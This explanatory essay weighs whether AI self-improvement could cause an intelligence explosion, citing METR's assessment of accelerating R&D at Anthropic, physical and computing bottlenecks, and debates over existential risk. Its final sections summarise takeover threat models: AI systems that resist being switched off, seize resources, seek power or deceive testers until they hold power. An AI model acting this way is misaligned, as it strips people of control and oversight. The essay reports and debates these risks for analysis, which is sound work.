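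The higher estimate is fragile too, dropping to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices in another way. In their model, any σ below 1 rules out an explosion unless ideas become easier to find as software improves, which they consider implausible. But a σ just below 1 still leaves room for a very large speed-up, as the table shows, so how high the limit is matters more than whether growth could continue for ever.

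Later work has not settled whether a shortage of computing would slow self-improvement. Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61, which comes from an existing economic model and describes how well one research task can replace another. An intelligence explosion occurs in 49 per cent of the simulations. However, the simulations leave out the computing that companies need for experiments and training, so they cannot show that a shortage of it would be harmless. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing and compare their progress. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster their work would go with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

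More efficient experiments would help in any case. If researchers could learn as much from tests a thousandth of the size, they could run a thousand times as many. This would raise the limit on the number of experiments once, but not remove it. To keep raising it, AI systems would have to keep getting better at using small models to predict how large ones behave.

Better methods may also need bigger training runs to be useful. As an extreme case, Cunningham and colleagues consider a model in which capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. If T stays at 10, raising A from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100, but raising A further has no effect. Past improvements in methods did favour large models, but perhaps only because companies were building larger models and looked for methods that suited them.

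### Chips, electricity and buildings

Companies can also buy more computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity is growing 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, it would grow a thousandfold in just under six years. Even if research needed computing and labour in fixed proportions, research effort could grow as fast as computing. It would grow more slowly if the largest models kept getting bigger, because the experiments would get bigger too.

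Electricity will limit this growth before long. Epoch AI has estimated that leading AI chips become about 1.4 times as energy-efficient each year, so increasing computing 3.3-fold a year requires about 2.4 times as much electricity each year. If AI started with 1 per cent of the world's electricity, it would need all of it in a little over five years, by which time computing would have grown about 600-fold. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres of all kinds used about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, and expected their consumption to roughly double by 2030.

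Construction times vary widely. Elon Musk's company xAI says it set up a data centre with 100,000 AI chips in 122 days in 2024, but it used an existing factory building and temporary gas turbines. The chip manufacturer TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began mass production there only in late 2024. American power plants that opened in 2023 had typically applied for a grid connection about five years earlier. Local opposition also causes delays, and Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

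Thorstad accepts that people can speed up mining, construction and power generation, but finds it implausible that all three could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. This is a strong argument against an explosion that depends on new hardware and takes days or weeks, but a weaker one against an explosion that takes ten years, because companies can build many factories in that time. Large enough profits from AI can also pay for more chips, which produce better AI, although this loop is slower than one that needs only software.

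An intelligence explosion on existing chips would avoid these construction delays. Whether that is possible depends on σ, so the delays matter most if thinking cannot substitute for computing power.

### Experiments and data from outside the computer

In *Godseed*, Özkural (2014) argues that physical experiments and manufacturing make a singularity unlikely. He calculated that it would otherwise arrive by 2035, but expected these bottlenecks to cause very significant slowdowns after 2030. He is clearly right about experiments in much of science. For example, a trial that follows patients for five years takes five years even if a machine designed the drug quickly.

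Machines can still reduce the number of experiments needed. DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, far more than laboratories could have measured. But DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 structures that biologists had worked out by experiment over several decades, and could not have built it without them.

AI research itself depends less on the outside world, because most of its experiments run on chips. Its main outside input is data. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that companies would use up the stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. They can replace some of it with problems whose answers a computer can check, just as AlphaZero trained on games against itself instead of human games. A computer can't check whether a joke is funny or a treaty will hold, so progress may be much slower on tasks like these.

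Researchers disagree about how much a lack of new data would slow self-improvement. Cunningham and colleagues cite one argument that most progress in algorithms comes from better data, and another that most of it comes from getting more out of the same data. If better data drove past progress, research that leaves the data unchanged will achieve less than the historical trend suggests. However, AI systems can help build new training exercises, so the data need not stay fixed.

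### How high are the physical limits?

The parts of a chip cannot shrink for ever. Thorstad points out that the smallest features of the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that the energy passing through denser circuits makes them overheat. He concludes that any route to better AI will eventually meet such limits. That is hard to deny, but it leaves open how much growth is possible first.

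In 2023 Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that the current type of chip could become about 200 times as energy-efficient before reaching its limits. Physics allows far more in principle. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, but such a machine would be a ball of plasma at around a billion degrees. Özkural thinks engineers are nowhere near able to create such conditions. The estimate for current chips is therefore a better guide than Lloyd's figure to what a company could build.

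Software has limits too. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of code that already uses half of a chip's capacity and so can become at most twice as fast. Thorstad suspects that algorithms in general may be close to the best possible. Yet by 2026, better algorithms had cut the computing needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700. Children learn to talk from fewer than 100 million words, whereas leading models train on trillions. Evolution gave children a head start, but the difference is so large that today's training methods are probably far from the best possible.

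Walsh suggests that intelligence may have a ceiling. He compares this to Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain only about 100 to 250 stable relationships. He sees no reason to think human intelligence is near the ceiling, but little reason to think the ceiling must be far above us. The second view seems too cautious. A human brain has to fit through the birth canal and run on about 20 watts, and its fastest signals travel at roughly 100 metres a second. None of these limits applies to a data centre. People also get around Dunbar's number by keeping records and forming organisations, which suggests that a limit on one brain need not limit a larger system.

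Yampolskiy replies that growth could look like an intelligence explosion long before it reached any such limit. But a high limit is no evidence that growth towards it will be fast.

### Problems that stay hard

Some problems remain hard for any computer, however good its programs are. Suppose a problem takes 2ⁿ steps and today's computers can solve it only up to n = 50. A computer a million times as fast could reach only n = 70, because 2²⁰ is about a million. Walsh concludes that even exponential progress is not enough to overcome such problems, and that no amount of progress will solve undecidable ones such as the halting problem.

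Walsh admits that approximate answers are often good enough. A famous example is finding the shortest route through a list of places. The Danish computer scientist Keld Helsgaun wrote a program that found a route through 1.9 million towns and other places around the world, and mathematicians have shown that it is at most 0.05 per cent longer than the shortest possible. Walsh rightly adds that for some other problems even a good approximation is out of reach.

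Yampolskiy answers that a machine can be superintelligent without solving undecidable problems, since there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty. This is convincing, because people cannot solve undecidable problems either. He also suggests that quantum computers or other new kinds of machine could avoid most of these limits. This is much less convincing, because quantum computers cannot solve undecidable problems, and most experts doubt that they can solve NP-hard ones quickly.

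The history of neural networks suggests that designing better AI doesn't require perfect solutions to hard problems. If it did, computational complexity would be a serious obstacle to self-improvement. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network of only three neurons can fit a given set of examples perfectly. Companies can now train networks with billions of weights because the weights only need to work well, not be the best possible.

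## Is AI already speeding up its own improvement?

Most estimates of r come from years when people did nearly all AI research. By 2026, AI systems were doing enough of the research at the leading companies for researchers to look directly for a speedup. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded in November that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. But the best publicly released models have improved at a steady rate since 2024, and Anthropic withheld most of the evidence behind METR's conclusion.

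### How AI can write most of the code and change little

The amount of code that AI writes is easy to count but is a poor measure of research speed. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week, spending 10 writing code and 30 reading results, choosing experiments and talking to colleagues. If an AI system writes nine tenths of the code, and the researcher spends one hour writing the rest and three hours checking the AI's work, the same week's work takes 34 hours. The table continues this example with invented figures.

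| What speeds up | Assumption | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher's work | 40 hours become 34 | 1.18 times |
| Research effort | Labour and experiments count equally, and there are no extra experiments | √1.18, or 1.08 times |
| Overall progress | Half comes from research and half from bigger training runs, which grow as before | 1.04 times |

AI writes 90 per cent of the code in this example, yet progress is only 4 per cent faster.

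The real figures at Anthropic may be much larger. In July METR (2026) published a note on what an eightfold rise in the company's code output would imply. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, they would now be 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as productive under a standard economic formula. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. Kwa, who wrote the note, says that the assumptions and the conclusion are his own and that others at METR disagree.

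His calculation depends on the extra code being as useful as the old code. AI systems may write longer programs for the same job. Suppose each piece of useful code needs a fixed amount of human thought, and that thinking used to take half of everyone's time. Even with instant coding, people could produce at most twice as much useful code. If code output rises eightfold, either the thinking has become faster too or much of the new code is not useful in the way the old code was. Teams might, for example, test many more ideas in code but find good ones about as often as before.

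### Asking people and timing them

Surveys of researchers are another source of evidence, but people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a METR (2026) survey, technical workers said that AI had raised the value of their work 1.4 to 2 times, and also that they worked about three times as fast. METR considers such surveys a useful complement to other evidence, but flawed because people find it hard to answer complicated questions about quantities.

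METR has also run trials in which software developers are randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each task. In the first, in early 2025, experienced developers took 19 per cent longer with AI, although they believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. METR (2026) reported a second trial, with tools from late 2025, in which developers from the first trial took 18 per cent less time with AI and new recruits took 4 per cent less, though both estimates are compatible with no effect. METR thinks that AI probably was speeding up these developers by late 2025, and that the trial may greatly understate the gain because some of the developers and tasks that benefit most were missing.

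These trials are a poor guide to the models that Anthropic's researchers use now, which are several generations newer, but the trials are a good reason to distrust anyone's estimate of their own speed-up. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on such estimates from a staff survey to support its assessment of the risks from automated research. METR thought the survey was weak evidence because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

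### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October, METR had access to unpublished Anthropic data, including scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, staff numbers and internal surveys. It also interviewed about 15 employees. METR accepts no payment for this work, although AI companies give it free access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

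METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies publicly on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic therefore made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old rate.

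The answer depends largely on a few unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic's technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer unreleased models.

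Anthropic used more computing power for training each year, but METR is confident that this growth had not sped up. Faster growth would have been the simplest explanation for the acceleration. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it has lasted.

METR tentatively guesses that AI causes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, which is different from doing 80 per cent of the research. If Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, the acceleration is the extra 0.9, and AI's 80 per cent share is 0.72. Without AI's contribution, the pace would still be about 1.18 times the old one. METR also thinks that other causes played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025.

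Outsiders can't check the guess, because Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind it and more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. His reason is plausible, but METR says the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal.

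### How solid is the doubling?

METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Some of this uncertainty comes from the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies.

The drop to 1.4 is a serious problem for conclusions about AI in general. METR lists reasons why Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Suppose that Anthropic's scores used to rise by 10 points a year while the best scores in the industry rose by 14. If Anthropic now gains 19 points a year, its pace is 1.9 times its own old pace but only about 1.4 times the industry's. Part of the apparent acceleration would then be Anthropic catching up with the industry.

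The index also covers mainly tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on messier work. But METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen again recently, and AECI has sometimes understated how much more useful a new model was in practice. METR's staff did not all agree, but most of those who worked on the project think the pace has roughly doubled.

A single model's score can be a misleading guide to the rate of progress. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the company's earlier trend of 13.6 points a year, a gain equal to about five months of extra progress. The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was only one point above the same trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz accepts that the released models alone could be explained by a one-time jump at Mythos with no change in the rate of progress, but he thinks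 the unreleased models rule this out. If he is right, the best argument for acceleration depends on models that only Anthropic can run.

### How much faster would the researchers have to be?

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, follows the chain from code to progress in the opposite direction. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts with a doubling of overall progress and asks how much AI must be helping each researcher:

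1. Progress comes from better methods and from bigger training runs. If the runs grow no faster than before, methods have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Allowing for doubt about how much of the speed-up AI causes, she uses a range of 2 to 3.
2. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two count equally and experiments don't speed up, labour has to rise by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times.
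3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. She puts the total at about 10 times.

She compares this to a bubble in which Anthropic's researchers live through ten days for every day outside. In informal polls on the company's Slack, staff who used the best unreleased model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had estimated for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

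The match is less impressive than it looks. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. The figure of 10 also depends on the second step, because the required labour is larger if labour and computing are harder to substitute for each other. If σ, which measures how easily one replaces the other, is 0.5, even unlimited labour can only double research effort, so AI labour alone could never make methods improve 2.5 times as fast.

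If METR's finding is right, it is therefore evidence against a severe shortage of computing for experiments. The evidence would be weaker if Anthropic had also expanded its experiments faster than before, because METR's public statement rules out only faster growth in training. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but it has little confidence in this because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

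Cotra adds that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, although the doubling could also be a single jump.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR was at work, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. On Mowshowitz's reading of the company's prospectus, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), recursive self-improvement is its core business plan. Such a plan gives Anthropic a reason to persuade investors that AI is already speeding up its research. But the company also has a reason to be careful, because false statements in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits.

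Its safety policy contains a threshold for this kind of acceleration. The policy compares the pace of improvement with what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and also with the fastest long stretch of progress that it has seen without such help. The pace must have doubled, so that one year brings as much progress as two would have before. Automation must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration. Anthropic can either observe such a doubling or expect one. Its public position changed quickly:

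| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic said |
|---|---|
| August | Its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than 2 times |
| September | It had found no sustained doubling of its pace due to AI |
| 26 October | It might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened |
| 2 November | This had happened before, and it might "imminently" reach the threshold |
| 9 November | Its new model Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, though this was uncertain |
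| 10 November | It had reached the threshold, judging by what it expected from future models |

The October statement comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and those of 2 and 10 November come from amendments to it. Zinner (2026) compares the versions in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* and points out that the last two rows are compatible. On 9 November Anthropic judged one finished model, and on 10 November it made a forecast about future models.

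A company that acts on a forecast can react sooner than one that waits for proof, because by the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research behind them is already months old. But outsiders cannot assess Anthropic's forecast. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, and its forecasts for future models are among the material it kept out of METR's report.

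The August figure was also closer to the threshold than readers could tell. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private version put its central estimate just below 2 and called a higher true figure plausible, although the company thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) therefore calls it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations lean towards thinking they had not.

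The change from "less than 2" in August to "met" in November is smaller than it sounds, because the underlying estimate has been near 2 for months. Anthropic's judgement about the future has changed more than any of its published measurements. After METR's report, McCandlish said that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research "but it's hard to say exactly how much", and promised that the company would publish its own analysis.

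### The public record since 2024

The ECI, Epoch AI's public index of released models, shows no acceleration in 2026. The best score was about 142 in December 2024 (OpenAI's o1), 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra). Epoch AI finds a trend of about 14 points a year since September 2024. The best score rose by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, which is close enough to the trend to require no new cause.

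The steady trend is faster than the one before it. Epoch AI found that the best score began to rise 90 per cent faster in about April 2024. In another analysis, Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve, including straight lines and hyperbolas, to four measures of capability and checked how well each predicted results left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed acceleration. In both analyses, Epoch AI links the acceleration to reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem at length before they answer.

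AI systems did little AI research in early 2024, so the earlier acceleration shows that people can nearly double the pace of progress by finding a better way to train models. A doubling at one company in late 2025 could have a similar cause, and METR thinks that causes other than AI were important at first.

Doubling the efficiency of AI software adds about 4.5 points on the ECI, so a straight line already means exponential growth in efficiency. But if AI were speeding up progress throughout the industry, the line should eventually bend upwards. Naam cites the lack of a bend as evidence against an intelligence explosion.

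His evidence is good but lags behind METR's, because the ECI relies on released models, while METR saw the scores of models that Anthropic had finished only weeks earlier. Anthropic may also have accelerated without overtaking the industry's trend by much. The next few rounds of releases will therefore be a fair test of METR's conclusion. If models as good as the unreleased ones reach the public and the ECI still rises by 14 points a year, most of Anthropic's doubling probably came from catching up or from its choice of benchmarks.

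### What AI can do without help

Anthropic also tracks how much of its research Claude "leads", meaning it does the work under human supervision. By its count, the share rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Claude models made the ratings, so an independent check would be useful. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of the year.

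Six months of data are not much to extrapolate from, and the share of work Claude does is not a measure of how much faster the work gets done. Suppose that the 26 per cent refers to the time people would have needed, and that Claude now does this part instantly. Amdahl's law then limits the overall pace to 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times what it was. If AI has raised Anthropic's pace by more than that, most of the gain must come from helping people with the work they still lead. Employees likewise told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly as an assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

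In September OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But the company's figures also show that people intervened in more than half of the successful tasks in its 4-to-8-hour category. Noahpinion reports that Naam and another writer, Theo Jaffee, take OpenAI's data as a sign that AI can still automate only short pieces of the research process.

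That is a fair description of unaided work, but it is weaker evidence about speed, because an intervention may take two minutes or half a day. If a person spends ten minutes correcting the AI's work on a task that would have taken them six hours, the task counts as a failure of automation even though the AI saved them most of that time.

Patel compares AI research to mathematics and expects the remaining interventions to disappear quickly. He says much of the research consists of collecting modest improvements, which takes great persistence and the ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields. AI systems were already good at both when they solved open problems in mathematics. He also expects automated engineers to build tens of thousands of times as many training exercises as companies have now, which would give the next models far more practice.

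A test by Kirgis and colleagues in July shows where the comparison with mathematics may fail. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* they gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two AI papers that had not yet been published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected the agents' research in both cases. An OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave similar results on one of the papers.

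A proof checker can verify a model's proof of a theorem, but no comparable program can check whether an experiment answers an interesting question or whether the conclusions follow from the results. The agents succeeded at the part of research that resembles Patel's description but failed at the part that experts have to judge. However, two papers are a very small sample, and the authors had already answered the same questions themselves, which may have made them harder to please. Better models have also appeared since.

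Much of the progress in AI comes from making training cheaper and more reliable, and a company can measure both, so Anthropic might not need agents that can write a good paper. According to McCandlish's summary, METR concluded that AI cannot yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model. A steady supply of less important contributions could still be enough to explain the doubling.

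### How strong is the feedback loop?

An intelligence explosion requires each gain in AI's abilities to help research enough to produce another gain at least as large. Suppose that new chips and staff bring 10 units of progress a year. Those 10 units make AI better at research, which brings another 5. The 5 then bring 2.5, and so on, so the total approaches 20. The strength of the loop is the ratio of each gain to the one before it, which is 0.5 here. In the growth equation, this ratio is c × r, where c measures how much research effort rises as software improves.

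If the strength stays below 1, progress settles at 1/(1 − strength) times the pace it would have without AI's help. With a strength of 0.5, it settles at twice that pace. If the strength is 1 or more, progress keeps accelerating until something else stops it.

Naam's estimate that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong puts its present strength between 0.1 and 0.2. Some illustrative figures, which are not his, show how diminishing returns at each step multiply:

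1. Software becomes 10 per cent more efficient, so a company can run 10 per cent more AI researchers.
2. They duplicate some of each other's work, and people and experiments are as scarce as before, so useful research effort rises by only 3 per cent.
3. Ideas are getting harder to find, so 3 per cent more effort improves the software by another 1.5 per cent.

A gain of 10 per cent has produced a further gain of 1.5 per cent, so the strength is 0.15. It would have to be almost seven times as large to reach 1.

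The figures of Cunningham and colleagues, with r at about 1 and c at about 0.6, give a strength of roughly 0.6.

METR did not estimate the strength, but its figures imply a value of about 0.4 if AI causes 80 per cent of the acceleration and the pace has already settled. At 1.9 times the old pace, the increase is 0.9. AI causes 0.72 of that increase, which is about 0.4 of the new pace.

| Source | Strength of the loop | Pace compared with no help from AI |
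|---|---|---|
| Naam | 0.1 to 0.2 | 1.1 to 1.25 times |
| METR, if the pace is 1.3 times the old one | 0.2 | 1.2 times |
| METR, if it is 1.9 times | 0.4 | 1.6 times |
| METR, if it is 3 times | 0.5 | 2.1 times |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 0.6 | 2.5 times |

The comparison is rough, because METR's figures include progress from bigger training runs and the others concern software. Still, Naam's estimate fits only the low end of METR's range. If Anthropic's pace has really doubled because of AI, he has underestimated the loop's strength by a factor of two or more. No row of the table reaches 1, so one can accept METR's conclusion and still expect no explosion.

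This argument's weak point is its assumption that the pace has settled. A loop with a strength above 1 would also pass through 1.9 on its way up. The strength may also be rising. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that it is, and Anthropic's models became much more useful as researchers during 2026. But Garicano and Imas found that ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find, which is evidence against a rise.

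### What would the start of an explosion look like?

A single doubling is not enough to distinguish the two cases. The table illustrates this with the progress made in each of five half-years, starting from 10 units. In the first row, AI's help has a strength of 0.5. In the second, each half-year brings 1.4 times as much progress as the one before.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
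| Settles at a faster pace | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 18.8 | 19.4 |
| Keeps accelerating | 10 | 14 | 19.6 | 27.4 | 38.4 |

The two rows differ by about 12 per cent in the third half-year. A measurement like METR's, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, could not detect that difference. By the fifth half-year, one row is twice the other. If Anthropic's acceleration began in October 2025, its scores in 2027 should show which row is closer to the truth, provided that the company's chips and staff keep growing at the same rate as before. If they grow faster, progress could keep accelerating without a stronger loop.

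Ord's analysis shows that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the time between generations shrinks towards zero. The relevant time is how long a new model takes to improve the research that produces its successor. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models within about four months, but this doesn't show that each helped to build the next, since a company can train several models side by side.

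Outsiders also have a few measurements. In the spring, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* looked at benchmark scores, the revenue of AI companies, the productivity of their researchers and the price of computing. If algorithms improve faster than the supply of chips grows, each chip can do more valuable work, so the price of renting one should rise. But the price would also rise if more people wanted to use chatbots. Todd concluded at the time that it was too early to tell whether an acceleration had begun.

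An experiment would be more convincing than any of these trends. A company could randomly pick some of its research teams, limit them to a model from a year earlier for a month or two, and compare their results with those of the other teams. This would measure how much the newer model helps without relying on people's impressions of their own speed. Repeating the experiment with each new model would show whether the gain from one generation to the next is growing or shrinking. METR's trials with software developers had problems because some participants and tasks dropped out, but a company can assign its own staff more easily than METR can assign volunteers.

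The share of tasks that AI completes without help is a less direct sign, although it would matter a great deal if those tasks included deciding what to investigate. People still set OpenAI's research priorities. Chan and colleagues, who include Hinton, Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, take an intelligence explosion seriously enough to ask what would follow if automated research triggered one. Those two companies hold nearly all the data that could give an early warning.

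## If there is no intelligence explosion, how much of the danger remains?

A sceptic can be right that there will be no intelligence explosion and still have good reason to worry about AI. The most famous argument for fearing AI depends on a machine becoming so capable so quickly that nobody can stop it. Other arguments require only machines that are very capable and hard to control, which steady progress could also produce.

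### The argument from a sudden takeover

An existential catastrophe is one that wipes out humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential. Thorstad credits the best-known argument that AI could cause one to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. In outline:

1. Self-improving AI becomes superintelligent within years at most, and perhaps within hours.
2. One project therefore gets so far ahead of its rivals that its AI can take control of the world.
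3. A very intelligent machine could have almost any goal (the Orthogonality Thesis).
4. Almost any goal gives a machine reason to acquire resources and to prevent people from switching it off (the Instrumental Convergence Thesis).
5. So unless people take strong precautions, humanity may soon suffer an existential catastrophe.

Without an intelligence explosion, there is much less reason to believe that one system would gain a decisive lead. Bostrom accepts that a slower rise would give rival projects more time to compete and people more time to react. The claims about machines' goals don't depend on speed, so they would still apply to machines that improved gradually.

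### Arguments that work at ordinary speed

In a 2021 report, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith argued for existential risk by 2070 without relying on an intelligence explosion. He estimated the probability of each step of the argument, given that the earlier ones are true.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build AI systems that make plans, understand their situation and outperform people at powerful tasks | 65% |
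| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power in harmful ways | 65% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplied together, these give about 5 per cent. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

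Thorstad welcomes arguments of this kind but thinks their proponents have more to prove. The machines Carlsmith describes would gain power by ordinary means, such as hacking, money and access to weapons. Thorstad replies that even deliberately using every nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of an existential catastrophe. This is a good reason to doubt the fifth step, but a disaster that killed a billion people would be terrible even if humanity recovered.

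He also argues that a more distant threat is less urgent, because later generations will be richer and better informed. But doubts about an explosion do not by themselves show that the threat is distant, since human-level machines could still arrive soon.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control even if no machine seized it:

1. Economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
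2. AI will become cheaper or better than people in most of these roles.
3. Competition will push companies and states to use AI even if their leaders have doubts.
4. Institutions will then have less reason to serve people, who will have less power to object.

Governments that live on oil revenue instead of taxes often give their citizens little say, which supports the last step. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and remained one, so the loss of influence is not inevitable. The second step is also far from complete. In July 2026 Noahpinion observed that people were keeping their jobs for longer and that AI had not significantly disrupted employment.

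Misuse requires even less of an AI system. The economist Noah Smith sees a substantial chance that AI will kill most people within a decade or two by designing viruses. In his introduction to Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* (2026), he says it may hardly matter whether a doomsday cult, a suicidal individual or an AI system releases them. This argument depends only on a capable design tool, someone willing to use it and inadequate defences. But an attack also takes materials, equipment and practical skill.

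### "AI without fear"

Landgrebe and Smith, whose book is subtitled *Artificial Intelligence without Fear*, think AGI is impossible, so they conclude that no machine could decide to take over society. They answer Elon Musk's warning that AI could become an immortal dictator with "Relax. Machines will not rule the world." They also say that much of the money now going into AI research may be wasted.

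Even if they are right about AGI, their conclusion covers only machines that match people in general intelligence. A much more limited machine can help someone attack a hospital's computers. And if, as they argue, AI cannot cope with complex systems such as markets and wars, people who put it in charge of them are taking a serious risk.

Thorstad draws more limited conclusions. He thinks doubts about the singularity hypothesis should lower people's estimates of existential risk and make them less willing to pay for brain preservation in the hope of a digital afterlife. He also thinks these doubts make it less urgent, though still important, to pass "windfall clauses", which would oblige AI companies to share extreme profits.

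Thorstad's main practical concern is the hypothesis's effect on charity. He says it helped move donations within effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, away from global health and towards preventing existential catastrophe. The podcast episode Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad* puts the money diverted from proven causes at hundreds of millions. Thorstad would rather concentrate on present problems such as poverty, disease and the rise of authoritarianism.

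This is a strong argument against grants that make sense only if a sudden takeover is likely, but a weaker one against grants for pandemic defences or better control of AI systems, which would be useful even without an intelligence explosion.

### AI as normal technology

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, technologies that take decades to transform society. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity statistics, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers to benefit from it.

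On this view, most benefits and harms come from using AI, not from developing it, which gives people many chances to intervene. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, say this would still be true even if AI improved itself, because many limits on its power lie outside the system. For example, improving a model does not give it a medical licence. However, a system can break into computers without such permission.

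"AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, calls catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI causes disaster by acting against its makers' intentions, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. The uncertainty was similar in early 2025, when astronomers gave an asteroid a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 and further measurements then removed the doubt. The risk of nuclear war is different, because no measurement taken today could settle whether one will happen.

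Narayanan and Kapoor's main reason for optimism is that organisations test a system on minor tasks before they trust it with important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them from a shop, its owners would shut it down long before they let it run a factory. This testing catches obvious failures, but a deceptive system might behave well until it had power. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that developers can look inside a model for signs of deception. So far, however, researchers can explain only part of what happens inside leading models.

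In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor worry more about inequality, mass surveillance and the concentration of power, which they consider extremely serious but unlikely to be existential. Their general remedy is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, so they would put the main defences against phishing in email filters and web browsers.

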